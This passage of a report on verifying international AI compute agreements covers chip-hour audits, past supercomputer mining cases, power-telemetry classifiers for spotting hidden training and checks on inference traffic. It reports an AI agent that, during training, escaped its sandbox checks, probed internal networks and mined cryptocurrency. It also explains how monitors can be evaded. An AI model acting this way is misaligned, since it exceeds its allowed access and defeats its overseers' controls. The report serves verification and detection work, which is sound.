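A percentage can also mislead when it applies to a whole company. If an operator has a million such chips, 6% is 60,000, enough to finish the 10^26 FLOP run in about 48 days. If all 60,000 were in the example cluster, they would make up most of it. The inspector should therefore state the permitted error in chip-hours and apply it to each site.

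Repeated audits might work better than a single one. If the errors in each report were independent, they would partly cancel out, and the average of 34 reports (about 480 days' worth) would be nearly six times as accurate as one. A secret run would skew the accounts in the same direction every time. But many honest errors also persist, such as a wrong conversion between two kinds of chip or a project the company always miscategorizes. An inspector should still keep a running total and try to trace any discrepancy that does not average out.

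*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, argues that verifying only high-level figures, such as the ratio of training to inference, is not enough. This is probably right for a public disclosure on its own, but it applies less to an auditor who can open individual entries and test them.

### Identifying scientific jobs by what they run

Scientific computing centres have spent years trying to learn what their users run, to plan new machines and to catch misuse such as cryptocurrency mining. One of their main tools, XDMoD, began as a way to independently audit a US programme of shared supercomputers. It compares the path of a job's main program with the names of 188 known applications.

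Simakov and colleagues applied this method to records from 2011 to 2017. They could name the application for about 39% of the computing used. For another 15.6% they had the program's details but found no match, and for the rest they had no such details, mainly because some machines didn't yet collect them. Where the data existed, the method identified roughly 70% of use. On Blue Waters, more than 90% of use matched a known application, 7.8% did not, and 0.9% had missing data.

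Most unidentified jobs are probably innocent. Simakov and colleagues cite an earlier machine-learning study that found 80–90% of the unmatched jobs were code users had written themselves. An inspector still can't dismiss unidentified jobs, because 7.8% of the example cluster would be 7,800 chips, enough to complete the secret run in about a year.

The identified jobs are also less certain than they seem, because matching by name relies on users to name their programs honestly. Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues (2025) note in *SIREN* that users can change job and file names as they like. A job written in Python shows up only as "python", the program that runs the user's code. That is a serious gap for an AI agreement, since most AI training software uses Python.

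*XALT*, a newer tool from the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), records which software libraries a program needs, as well as the job's size and duration. Its second version also tracks Python packages, but each site can filter what it records, so an inspector would want to see the filter. According to XALT's documentation, sites can filter because the volume of data would otherwise be overwhelming.

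SIREN adds a "fuzzy hash", a short code that changes only slightly when the file does, to help it recognise modified versions of known programs. *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification* (2024) explored this approach with scientific software at the University of Basel. Jakobsche and colleagues tried SIREN on the LUMI supercomputer with 12 volunteers, who ran 13,448 jobs. One program had an uninformative name, but its code, libraries and function names all matched those of a program whose file name identified it as *icon*. The libraries confirmed that it was climate or weather software.

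This is encouraging, but the volunteers weren't trying to hide anything. SIREN also missed programs with their libraries built in and programs inside containers, the sealed packages in which AI software often runs. For Python jobs, it could list the packages in use. If a job described as a fluid simulation loads PyTorch, a popular AI library, the inspector has reason to ask why. The use may be legitimate, since scientists use machine learning too.

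### Does the project make sense?

Because software can identify a program but not the reason for running it, someone who knows the field has to judge the project. In Simakov and colleagues' data, the largest 1% of awards (133) received more than a third of all the hours, so a reviewer can cover much of the computing time by judging a few projects. Approval doesn't show that a project did any computing, however, since 4,688 of the 13,226 awards went completely unused.

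For a large project, an independent scientist could start by estimating how many computing hours the stated problem needs, since the speed of common simulation programs is well known. A team that uses ten times as many should have a reason, such as a finer grid or many repeated runs. The project should also have produced roughly the expected amount of output, and the people named on it should be able to explain that output. A lack of publications proves little, because secretive or unsuccessful projects may have none.

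An inspector can also compare a job's resource use with what is normal for its supposed application. On Stampede, a supercomputer in Texas, average memory use showed no trend over several years for nine of the ten most-used applications, but network traffic varied widely, even between jobs that ran the same program. Unusual memory use is therefore more suspicious than unusual traffic. These figures come from ordinary processors before 2018, so an inspector would need new ones for accelerators.

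Rerunning part of the work is a stronger test. The inspector takes a saved state from the middle of a simulation, runs the simulation from there for a short stretch on trusted machines, and compares the results with the originals. They usually won't match exactly, because parallel machines add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding. In a weather model, these differences grow quickly. The two sides would have to agree on a tolerance, and either keep the stretch short or compare averages instead of individual values. For a weapons laboratory, the trusted machines could be in a jointly secured room and output only whether the results agreed.

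The operator could also move sensitive simulations to machines that are poor at AI training, such as clusters of ordinary processors. Inspectors could then largely ignore those machines. Moving the simulations is expensive if the programs already depend on accelerators.

A less demanding option is to exempt a small amount of non-AI work from detailed checks. If the exemption covered 1,000 of the example's chips, a cheater would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP with them. However, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, which is too much under the draft treaty.

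## How unauthorized cryptocurrency mining on supercomputers was detected

The best-documented cases of people running hidden work on institutional computers involve cryptocurrency mining. Staff, contractors and intruders have mined on research machines since at least 2014, and an AI agent did so recently. These cases provide evidence about what exposes hidden computing. However, the miners were deceiving the computer's operator, who in covert training would be the one deceiving an inspector.

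Cryptocurrency miners compete by guessing numbers. In Bitcoin, for example, the first miner to find a number that brings a block's hash below a target gets to add that block of payments to a public ledger. Miners can find such a number only by trying a great many. Most join a pool, a server that assigns ranges of numbers to try and divides the reward. The machines need to exchange almost no data with one another, but they have to contact something outside the cluster.

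### Staff, contractors and a mislabelled program

The *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2014) from the US National Science Foundation's (NSF) Office of Inspector General describes a researcher who mined bitcoin on two NSF-funded university supercomputers. The researcher claimed to be testing the machines, but neither university had authorised any tests. One of the logins went through a mirror site in Europe, possibly to conceal the activity. The bitcoins were worth $8,000–10,000 at the time, a small fraction of the value of the computing time used to mine them. Their price later rose so much that an auction returned almost $820,000 to the NSF, according to a later edition of the report.

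Harvard had a similar case in 2014. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for ‘Dogecoin’ Mining Operation* quotes an internal email about someone who had used the university's Odyssey cluster to enter a mining contest. Harvard permanently banned the person from its research computers, and officials declined to comment.

Three employees of the nuclear research centre in Sarov, a closed Russian city, mined bitcoin on the centre's computers. They did so mostly at night and on unused machines, according to court materials cited in The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019). The centre keeps its supercomputers on a network isolated from the internet, as The Moscow Times' *Russia Busts Crypto Miners at Secret Nuclear Weapons Lab* explains. The three were discovered because they connected one to the internet, according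 to Nextgov's *Russian Nuclear Scientists Were Arrested for Using a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin* (2018). It is unclear how soon anyone noticed.

The Sarov miners used idle machines, so their colleagues' jobs would have run as usual, giving them little reason to complain. By contrast, CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, detected "a serious impairment of its infrastructure" from a contractor's mining and immediately reported it, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020). The contractor had legitimate access to the machines for data archiving and software support. ACS Information Age's *CSIRO cryptocurrency miner pleads guilty* dates the job to January and February 2018, so the mining lasted two months at most, compared with up to five at Sarov.

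In a smaller case, a false label misled an administrator. *Malware incident* (Pooyan, 2024), a log entry from a laboratory at the University of California, Riverside, describes a server with unusually high processor use. The program responsible was called "kswapd0", the name of a part of Linux that manages memory, so Pooyan first adjusted the memory settings. The program was actually a miner, and it ran for about two days. The real kswapd0 belongs to the system itself, but the miner was running under an account called "testuser".

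### The break-ins of May 2020

In May 2020, intruders with stolen logins got into at least a dozen supercomputers in Germany, Britain, Switzerland and Spain, according to SiliconANGLE's *Supercomputers in Europe hacked to run cryptocurrency mining software* (2020). Many researchers have accounts at several centres, which helped the intruders move from one to the next. Some of the mining software ran only at night.

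The evidence for mining is mixed, although news reports treated the whole episode as mining. EGI (2020), a federation of European computing centres, said that mining software had affected the targets "in some instances". SecurityWeek reported that EGI's security team described two incidents that "may or may not be correlated". Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) reports that machines in the first incident contacted a mining pool. In the second, the intruders used one program to gain full control and another to remove their traces from the logs. The British attacks resembled the second incident, and the University of Edinburgh denied that the break-in at its ARCHER supercomputer was related to mining, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020).

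*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) suggests that mining may have been camouflage for something else. Davenport led the response at the University of Bath, whose cluster was under attack from 3 May. Other centres' warning arrived late on 11 May, in an email with an uninformative subject line. Two days later, Bath's administrator concluded that intruders had got in and took the cluster offline. The warning that reached ARCHER, another British supercomputer, came from the German centre Jülich through the manufacturer Cray's German office and then its British one. Bath might have known sooner if the centres had reported incidents to a common body. Inspectors could set up a similar body for agreements that cover many sites.

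### An AI agent that mined during its own training

*Let It Flow* (2025), by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes mining that no person seems to have intended. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the paper to wider attention. The team was using reinforcement learning to train ROME, an agent that writes and runs code. The agent practised in a sandbox, a workspace meant to be isolated from other systems.

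Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the team compared the times of the alerts with system readings and records of the AI agent's actions. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred while the agent was using tools and running code. The team found in the logs that the agent had started these steps itself, though none of its tasks called for them. It had also opened a connection to an outside address that could let someone bypass the firewall's checks on incoming traffic.

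The team noted that the first warning came from the firewall, not from its training curves. A job scheduler would probably have shown nothing unusual either, since the mining used chips already assigned to an authorised job. The team could tell from the alerts that something was wrong, but needed the agent's logs to find out what. An inspector who received only the alerts would have to ask the operator for those logs.

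| Case | Who mined | Computing used | How long | What exposed it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two NSF-funded supercomputers | A researcher | Over $150,000 worth | Not disclosed | Reports to the inspector general; the first clue is not public | NSF OIG |
| Harvard's Odyssey | A member of the university | "Significant resources" | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | The Harvard Crimson |
| Sarov | Three employees | $17,700 in damage | May to September 2017, mostly at night | An internet connection on an isolated machine | The Moscow Times; Nextgov |
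| CSIRO | A contractor | At least A$76,000 worth | Two months at most | Impaired systems | Australian Federal Police |
| Riverside laboratory | An intruder | All of one server's processor | About two days | High processor use | Pooyan |
| European centres, 2020 | Unidentified intruders | Not disclosed | Ten days of intrusion at Bath, where mining is unconfirmed | At Bath, warnings from other centres | Davenport |
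| Alibaba-affiliated team | An AI agent | Not disclosed | On and off, over several runs | Firewall alerts matched with the agent's logs | *Let It Flow* |

Network activity exposed the mining in two of these cases, and strain on the machines exposed it in two others. None of the accounts mentions a usage report, a program trained to recognise mining or a colleague who became suspicious, although any of these could have helped reveal the mining in cases where the first clue is not public.

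### Ways to recognise a miner

Administrators can automatically check for several features of mining software, the simplest of which is its need for an outside connection. A firewall can block the addresses of known pools, but this would probably have failed in 2020, because the pool server was not a public one and, in Cado Security's view, probably belonged to the attackers. Allowing connections only to approved destinations, and investigating attempts to reach any other, is safer. One suspicious address can also lead to others. Cado Security found the pool server's security certificate on eight more servers, one of them in a supercomputer cluster at an American university that may have been another victim.

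Performance counters, which record events such as the instructions a processor carries out and the times it waits for memory, are another source of evidence. Bitcoin mining repeats a short sequence of integer operations, while most simulations rely on floating-point arithmetic, so their counts look very different. But Monero, the currency that the 2020 attackers apparently wanted, is now mined by running random programs that use many parts of an ordinary processor, including its floating-point hardware. A detector trained only on Bitcoin mining could miss it.

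A miner also draws fairly steady power because it seldom waits for other machines or saves large files, but a well-tuned simulation can look much the same. Power readings are therefore more useful for checking a claim that machines are idle, as the ones at Sarov were supposed to be, than for identifying what a busy machine is doing.

Software can also classify a program by how its processes communicate. A large simulation runs as many processes on different machines, and an administrator can record how much data each process sends to each of the others. In a weather model, each process handles one patch of the map and exchanges data mostly with the processes handling neighbouring patches. In some other programs, every process exchanges data with all the others. A classifier learns these patterns from known programs and finds the closest match for a new job. Mining processes exchange almost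 no data with each other, but the same is true of a legitimate program that tests thousands of molecules separately, so a lack of traffic is only a reason to investigate further.

The measured accuracy of such a detector depends heavily on how its developers tested it. If the test uses the same programs as the training data, with slightly different inputs, the detector only has to recognise programs it was trained on. A better test uses programs that were left out of the training data entirely, and includes miners that run slowly or under false names.

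Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, because miners are rare. Suppose that a supercomputer runs 100,000 jobs a month and ten of them are miners. A detector that catches nine of the ten, and wrongly flags 1% of the honest jobs, gives nine correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If only 1% of the falsely flagged jobs also contact an unexplained outside address, checking for both signs reduces the false alarms to about ten. (All these rates are invented.)

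An inspector looking for a large training run has fewer jobs to check. A cluster of 100,000 chips can hold at most 100 jobs of 1,000 chips at once. A detector with the same false alarm rate would wrongly flag about one of them, and the inspector could examine all 100 by hand. This advantage shrinks if the operator splits the run into many smaller jobs.

### What changes when the operator is the deceiver

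In all of these cases, the operators of the machines wanted to stop the mining once they knew about it, and CSIRO called the police. An operator that trains a model covertly can ignore its own alarms, so someone independent has to collect the readings for these methods, as with job records. Even the intruders of 2020, who controlled the machines only briefly, could remove their traces from the logs.

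The comparison is closer if a cloud customer breaks the agreement and the provider is honest. The provider controls the firewall and the logs, as Alibaba Cloud did, and has no reason to hide what they show. But the customer has paid for the chips, so the provider will see no missing hours or unexpected costs.

Training's network traffic is also almost the opposite of mining's. The chips exchange a lot of data with each other but need no outside server, since the operator can load the training data beforehand, so a list of suspicious addresses would be of little use. Recording how processes communicate is more promising, at least where the operator has declared only inference. On other clusters the training may be legitimate, whereas mining for private gain on a university's machines almost never is.

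Miners can also use scattered idle machines and stop every morning without losing much work. If the 20,000-chip run in the example stopped for 12 hours a day, it would take at least 290 days instead of 145. It is also far larger than any of these mining operations. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it would use about $139 million worth of computing, more than 900 times as much as the NSF researcher used. Even a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would use about $1.4 million worth. Computing centres noticed much smaller thefts, but that is little reassurance without knowing how many they missed.

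Nobody knows what share of miners were caught, because the public record contains only those who were, and probably not all of them. *Computer security at CERN* (Nowak, 2019), a message to a physicists' mailing list, mentions a case at the European particle physics laboratory with an estimated electricity cost of over 100,000 Swiss francs, and adds that it wasn't the first on the field's computers. This account is second-hand and unconfirmed. The known cases may also overrepresent careless miners, and a state hiding an AI training run would presumably take more care than the engineers caught mining at Sarov.

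An operator with unexplained chip-hours might blame them, perhaps truthfully, on an employee who was mining. The inspector should then ask for the account that received the coins. Bitcoin's ledger is public, so the inspector can look up the rewards and use the mining difficulty at the time to estimate how many guesses they required. If that much mining would have needed only a few hundred chips for a week, the operator still has to explain the remaining chip-hours.

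## Telling training from other work by power draw and chip telemetry

An operator can give a job a false name, but the job still uses electricity. Chips draw power in a different pattern when they train a model than when they serve one, and an inspector can measure this pattern without seeing any code, data or users' messages. Researchers use the term "workload classification" for inferring the kind of work from outside signals like this.

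### The rhythm of a training run

Training repeats the same step many times. In each step, the chips draw a lot of power while they do the intense arithmetic of calculating how the weights should change, then less while they exchange results. All the chips do this in sync, so the power draw of the whole run rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates this pattern using figures from published measurements, with computing taking up 55–80% of each step and power dropping by about 30% for the rest.

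The weight update depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so it appears as a brief lull. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found the update the easiest part of training to recognise. Saving a checkpoint can cause a longer lull but happens much less often.

Power draw during inference fluctuates without training's regular cycle because servers constantly add new requests and drop finished ones. Each request begins with a burst of heavy arithmetic to process the prompt, then depends more on memory as the server generates the answer token by token. Scientific jobs have no common pattern, but many simulations advance in equal time steps and exchange data after each one, so some probably have a cycle much like training's.

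An inspector can look for these patterns in several places.

| Where | How often it gives a reading | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's own telemetry | About once a second | The kind of work on each chip | The operator can forge it |
| A probe on the chip's power cable | Many thousands of times a second | The same, including single weight updates | Every chip needs a probe |
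| A meter on the building's supply | At least twice a second, if the inspector chooses it | The shared beat of a large run | Other work can have a similar beat |
| The electricity company's meter | Every 15 minutes or every hour | Total load | Far too slow to show the beat |

### Tests on individual chips

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of the readings that Nvidia chips report, including power, temperature and memory use. They made 1,404 recordings on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. From these they built a random forest, a classifier that combines the results of many decision trees, to identify training. It correctly classified 98.2% of 30-second stretches from runs that weren't used to build it. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else.

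They also tested 20 families of disguised training over five rounds, improving the classifier after each round. To measure how well it detected new disguises, they trained it on all the families except one and tested it on that one. For 18 of the families, it detected an average of 95% of the disguised training. The paper's headline range of 43–87% is for the other two, whose designers had studied how an earlier version of the classifier worked. Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. An inspector should therefore keep the classifier secret and update it often.

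These tests used single machines with at most eight GPUs, and the results hold only if nobody forges the readings. Forgery is less of a worry when an honest cloud provider is checking a customer, because the customer doesn't control the host machine.

A separate power meter can also catch some of what telemetry misses. Rahman and Tajdari measured one desktop computer's power draw at the wall socket. In ordinary AI and scientific runs, the computer drew 68–80 watts more than the GPU's reported power. With some of the disguises, the difference was 180–230 watts.

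Gargiulo and Kulp avoided relying on the operator's readings by clamping a current probe around the power cable of one H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The probe took about ten million readings a second, but accuracy was still about 95% when they kept only one reading in 256, so a cheaper sensor might be enough.

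They then recorded four kinds of disguised training and again tested the classifier on each kind without training it on that kind. It detected at least 99% of three kinds and 48–88% of the fourth. Adding a rule that detects the dip in power during a weight update raised detection of the fourth kind to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69% in the models for which they report the slowdown. However, the inference in this experiment consisted only of reading prompts, so the 97% figure is weak evidence about a chat service, which spends much of its time generating answers.

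### Comparing a chip with its declared work

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a different approach, outlined earlier by Scher and Thiergart. The monitor learns only what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current draw from one H200 running a small model. The declared activities were reading prompts, generating answers and idling. Kimpson used one set of recordings to fit the monitor to normal readings and a second to set the threshold for an unusual one. The monitor scored overlapping five-second stretches and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive stretches crossed the threshold.

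The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training, including five kinds of disguised training, although it had learned from no examples of either. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, each between five seconds and four minutes long, within declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

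The false alarm rate is less certain than the rest of this result. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, and the one alarm came during that time. The monitor was run on less than half an hour of declared inference, too little to rule out six false alarms per hour of inference.

An alarm means only that the chip was doing something undeclared, not necessarily training. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. This approach therefore suits an inference service that runs a few known models. A cloud provider would need recordings of every customer's programs, and Kimpson did not test how well the method works with a long list of declared work.

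A classifier that detects training avoids this problem but may not work outside the laboratory that built it. Kimpson tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One labelled all the declared prompt reading as training, and the other missed one of the disguised runs completely.

### Making an honest reference recording

The monitor's most serious weakness is that it learns from a recording the inspector has to make on the operator's chips. If those chips are already training during the recording, the monitor can learn to accept training as normal. It then raises no alarm during a hidden run, just as it would raise none at a cluster with no hidden run.

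When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the monitor's threshold, the monitor missed one of the disguised runs entirely. It still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so an inspector who tested it with an undisguised run would have thought it was working.

An honest mistake can have the same effect. Kimpson trained one version of the monitor only on recordings of a chip generating answers, but set the alarm threshold using recordings that also included idle time. The idle time looked so unusual that the threshold ended up too high, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes. When Kimpson left idle time out of both sets, the alarm was on almost constantly while the chip was idle, which made that version useless too, though an inspector would have noticed the problem.

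The inspector therefore has to control both the probe and what runs on the chips during the recording. One way would be to choose the chips without notice, restart them, watch the operator load only the declared model, and supply the requests. Taking chips away like this would probably also interrupt any large training run that was using them.

The inspector should make reference recordings on several days, since a reference from one day wrongly flagged an average of 29% of the same work on other days. It is also worth testing the monitor occasionally with training that closely resembles the declared work. Kimpson compares the problem to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is proving that the template is genuine.

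### From one chip to 100,000

One false alarm in 8.8 hours sounds rare, but the example cluster has 100,000 chips:

100,000 chips ÷ 8.8 hours ≈ 11,400 false alarms an hour

Nobody could investigate three alarms a second, and there could be far more. Kimpson's short test of inference cannot rule out six false alarms an hour per chip, which would add up to about 600,000 an hour. An inspector has to pool the alarms by looking at how many chips are in alarm together and for how long.

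False alarms are probably brief, whereas a chip that trains for months should be in alarm for most of that time. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, a rate of 11,400 an hour would mean about 32 chips in false alarm at any moment, and 600,000 an hour would mean about 1,700. In either case, the 20,000 chips in the secret run would stand out.

A run on only 80 chips, enough to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a year, would be much harder to spot among 1,700 false alarms. The inspector might still find it by noticing that the same 80 chips always triggered alarms.

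This reasoning assumes that false alarms on different chips are largely independent, so that they average out. Suppose that 1% of honest chips are in alarm at any moment. With 100,000 independent chips, the number in alarm would be about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 31. If every pair of chips has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation grows by a factor of

√(1 + (100,000 − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of just 0.01, this factor is about 32 and the standard deviation is roughly 1,000. The number of false alarms could then easily double or fall close to zero, and adding more chips would hardly help.

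Some correlation is likely, because the chips in a cluster often run the same software, get busy at the same hours and share a cooling system. Kimpson's single chip also varied from day to day, with the monitor flagging 0.1% of idle time on one day and 9% on the next. A software update that changed every chip in the same way could trigger false alarms on thousands of an honest operator's chips overnight.

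To guard against this, the inspector could keep a few chips at the site running known work. If these chips start to trigger alarms too, the cause is probably something the whole cluster shares. If only one block of 20,000 chips triggers alarms and the known-work chips do not, the inspector should ask for that block's job records and rerun some of its declared work.

Cost is another obstacle, as a cluster of 100,000 chips would need 100,000 probes. Probes on a random sample of 1,000 chips would be enough to find a run on a fifth of the cluster, but only if the operator couldn't keep the run away from those chips.

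### One meter for a whole building

A meter on the building's power supply measures the chips' total power draw. When chips train together, their power draw rises and falls together, so the swing in the total grows in proportion to the number of chips. When groups of chips serve different users, their power draw mostly fluctuates at different times, so the swing in the total grows only with the square root of the number of groups.

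Suppose each chip in the example draws 700 watts while it computes. A 30% drop across 20,000 training chips is a swing of about 4.2 megawatts every second. If the other 80,000 chips serve users in groups of 72, and each chip's draw typically varies by 200 watts, their combined fluctuation is only about half a megawatt.

The beat is not perfectly regular, since a slow chip or a temperature change can alter the length of a step. Kimpson and colleagues therefore use a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. They split a five-minute recording into short overlapping pieces, measure the strength of each frequency in each piece, and look for one strong frequency that drifts slowly from piece to piece.

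With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of recordings, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

In most of these tests, the main run used 90% of the power that varied with the work. The method also caught every run in a test where this share fell as low as 20%, the same as the fraction of chips in the example. But every power trace was simulated, and nobody had checked the model of inference against a real service, so the method might work less well at a real data centre.

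Most of the eight kinds of disguise simulated did little to hide training. The most effective hid it in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but a real training run lasts for months, so an inspector can pool evidence over time.

Kimpson and colleagues compare each recording with 5,000 simulated ones in which no large training run takes place. If a share *p* of the simulated recordings look at least as suspicious, the real one gets a factor of 1/(2√*p*). The factor is 5 when *p* is 0.01 and about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5, as for a typical recording. The inspector multiplies the factors and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. If the recordings are independent, the chance of a false alarm at an honest site is at most one in 1,000, however long the inspector watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a large run, there were three false alarms.

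Against the most effective disguise, this test caught 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Waiting longer would not have caught most of the rest, because their recordings looked too much like those of honest work for the evidence to build up. But in small-scale training, this disguise needed 93% more computing to produce an equally good model. If the same were true at full scale, the 145-day run in the example would take about 280 days, giving every other check more time to detect it.

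Independence is a problem here too, since a harmless source of regular power swings could run for weeks. Kimpson and colleagues mention bulk inference, servers that only read prompts, and the chips' own power management as possible sources. They suggest keeping a list of known harmless signals for each site, as gravitational-wave observatories do, though an operator who knew the list could exploit it.

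Some data centres also install batteries or other equipment to smooth their power draw, because large swings strain the grid. A meter outside this equipment might not show the regular swings that training produces, so the inspector needs a meter between the equipment and the chips. If the equipment is inside the racks, one meter for the whole building is not enough.

### The amount of computing

Even a perfect power meter is poor at measuring how much computing took place, because the energy used per operation varies widely. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an Nvidia A100, depending mostly on the format of the numbers and partly on their values.

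In the worst case calculated, a power reading could fail to rule out hidden computing equal to 1.16 times everything the chip could do in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because some formats run faster than others. This is a cautious upper limit, but even a schedule built to match the expected energy hid 41% of the chip's capacity.

The limit fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions, which included letting the inspector rerun the declared work and measure its energy use. In the example cluster, that would still leave room for the equivalent of 5,900 chips. Power readings can help an inspector recognise training, but the inspector still needs an account of chip-hours.

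This matters most at a cloud provider or a scientific centre, where the inspector has to judge how large a training run is. A power meter alone would give only a rough estimate.

### What the electricity grid can show

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines what electricity companies could detect from outside. About 85% of commercial meters in the United States are smart meters that record use every 15 minutes or every hour. Companies also monitor the feeder lines that leave local substations, and can compare the power entering part of the network with the total on customers' meters. Any large difference points to a load that nobody is paying for.

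British Columbia's electricity company, BC Hydro, used this method against cannabis growers, who were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The company eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each site used 20–40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 H100s with their cooling.

These methods are best at finding undeclared sites. Parshall calculates that 20,000 H100s would draw about 32 megawatts around the clock. That would be less than a fifth of the load at only about fifty industrial sites in the United States, not counting data centres. Operators therefore have another reason to prefer a declared cluster, where the electricity company expects a large load.

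At a declared cluster, the company's meter can still test claims that chips are switched off or idle. In the A100 experiments, an idle chip drew 63–96 watts and a busy one about 370. If the operator in the example reported the secret run's 20,000 chips as idle, the site would use many megawatts more than expected for idle chips. The total would look about right, however, if the operator recorded those chips as serving customers.

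Power readings every 15 minutes might also show a large run stopping, since a single fault can halt all its chips at once. A sudden drop of 20 megawatts or more that soon reverses is worth asking about, although maintenance or a power fault could also cause it.

An inspector can rely on this evidence only if the electricity company is independent of the operator. Parshall assumes a domestic setting with trustworthy meters and does not consider off-grid power. A state breaking an agreement might control the electricity company, and a large data centre may have its own generators. An international inspector would need meters on every line into the site and on every generator.

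## Comparing a claimed inference service with its user traffic

An operator that records the example's 20,000 secret chips as serving customers is claiming that those chips answered requests. Inference services count the tokens users send to and receive from a model, because most companies bill by the token. An inspector can therefore check whether a service handled enough tokens to need all the machines the operator assigns to it.

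### From tokens to machines

The basic calculation is simple:

machines needed = tokens served per second ÷ tokens that one machine can handle per second

Input and output need separate calculations, since a model can read a prompt much faster than it can write an answer.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published unusually complete figures in early 2025, at the end of a week of technical releases listed in its *open infra index*. Atlas Cloud, which rents out AI servers, has reposted the text. In the 24 hours from noon on 27 February, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models took in 608 billion tokens and produced 168 billion. They ran on servers with eight Nvidia H800 chips each. DeepSeek put the average speed of a server at about 73,700 tokens per second for input or 14,800 for output. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

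608 billion ÷ 86,400 ÷ 73,700 ≈ 95 servers for input

168 billion ÷ 86,400 ÷ 14,800 ≈ 131 servers for output

That makes about 227 servers, and DeepSeek reported an average of 226.75.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because DeepSeek probably calculated its average speeds by dividing the tokens by the servers' time, which would guarantee a match. A company that exaggerated its number of servers would get lower speeds from the same division and still pass the test. The inspector therefore needs a speed that doesn't come from the operator's own accounts.

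Anyone can download DeepSeek's model, so outsiders have measured how fast it runs. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a test on 12 servers with eight H100s each. Each server handled 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second. An inspector using these speeds will get one of two answers, depending on how they treat caching. In DeepSeek's figures, 342 billion of the input tokens were text the service had already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation, so it could load stored results instead of recalculating them.

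| Speeds used | Servers for input | Servers for output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own averages | 95 | 131 | 227 |
| LMSYS's, with all input processed afresh | 135 | 87 | 222 |
| LMSYS's, with cached input taking no time | 59 | 87 | 146 |

The last row is closer to how the service worked, and it leaves more than a third of DeepSeek's servers unexplained. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek was hiding anything. LMSYS used prompts of a standard length on a prepared system, while real users send requests of all lengths at irregular times. An inspector who relied on published speeds could therefore find a larger gap at an honest company than the hidden fifth in the example.

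### Why honest services differ

Hardware and software account for some of the variation. The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, cite 2,200 tokens per second for each H200, a chip with more memory than the H100. If that figure counts only output tokens, DeepSeek would have needed about 110 H200 servers to generate its answers. Speeds also change quickly after a model's release, so an estimate that was fair in the first week could be badly wrong a month later. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a hundredfold improvement within 26 days on some hardware.

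The operator also chooses how fast each user gets an answer. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe how a server that handles many users at once produces more tokens in total but sends them to each user more slowly. DeepSeek's users received 20–22 tokens per second on average. A company that promises twice that speed or uses a larger model needs more machines for the same traffic.

The inspector can avoid most of these arguments by measuring the servers' speed on site. One way is to pick servers at random, confirm which model they run, and send them increasing numbers of realistic user requests until the answers become slower than the operator promises its customers. In the example, 80,000 chips could handle all the real traffic, so an operator claiming to need 100,000 would have to make each chip look 20% slower than it is, and the measurement must be accurate enough to detect that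 difference.

Reserve capacity is harder to determine. DeepSeek used 278 servers at its peak, 23% more than its average. If an operator bought 100,000 chips to cover a similar peak, about 18,400 would be spare on average, nearly as many as the secret run needs.

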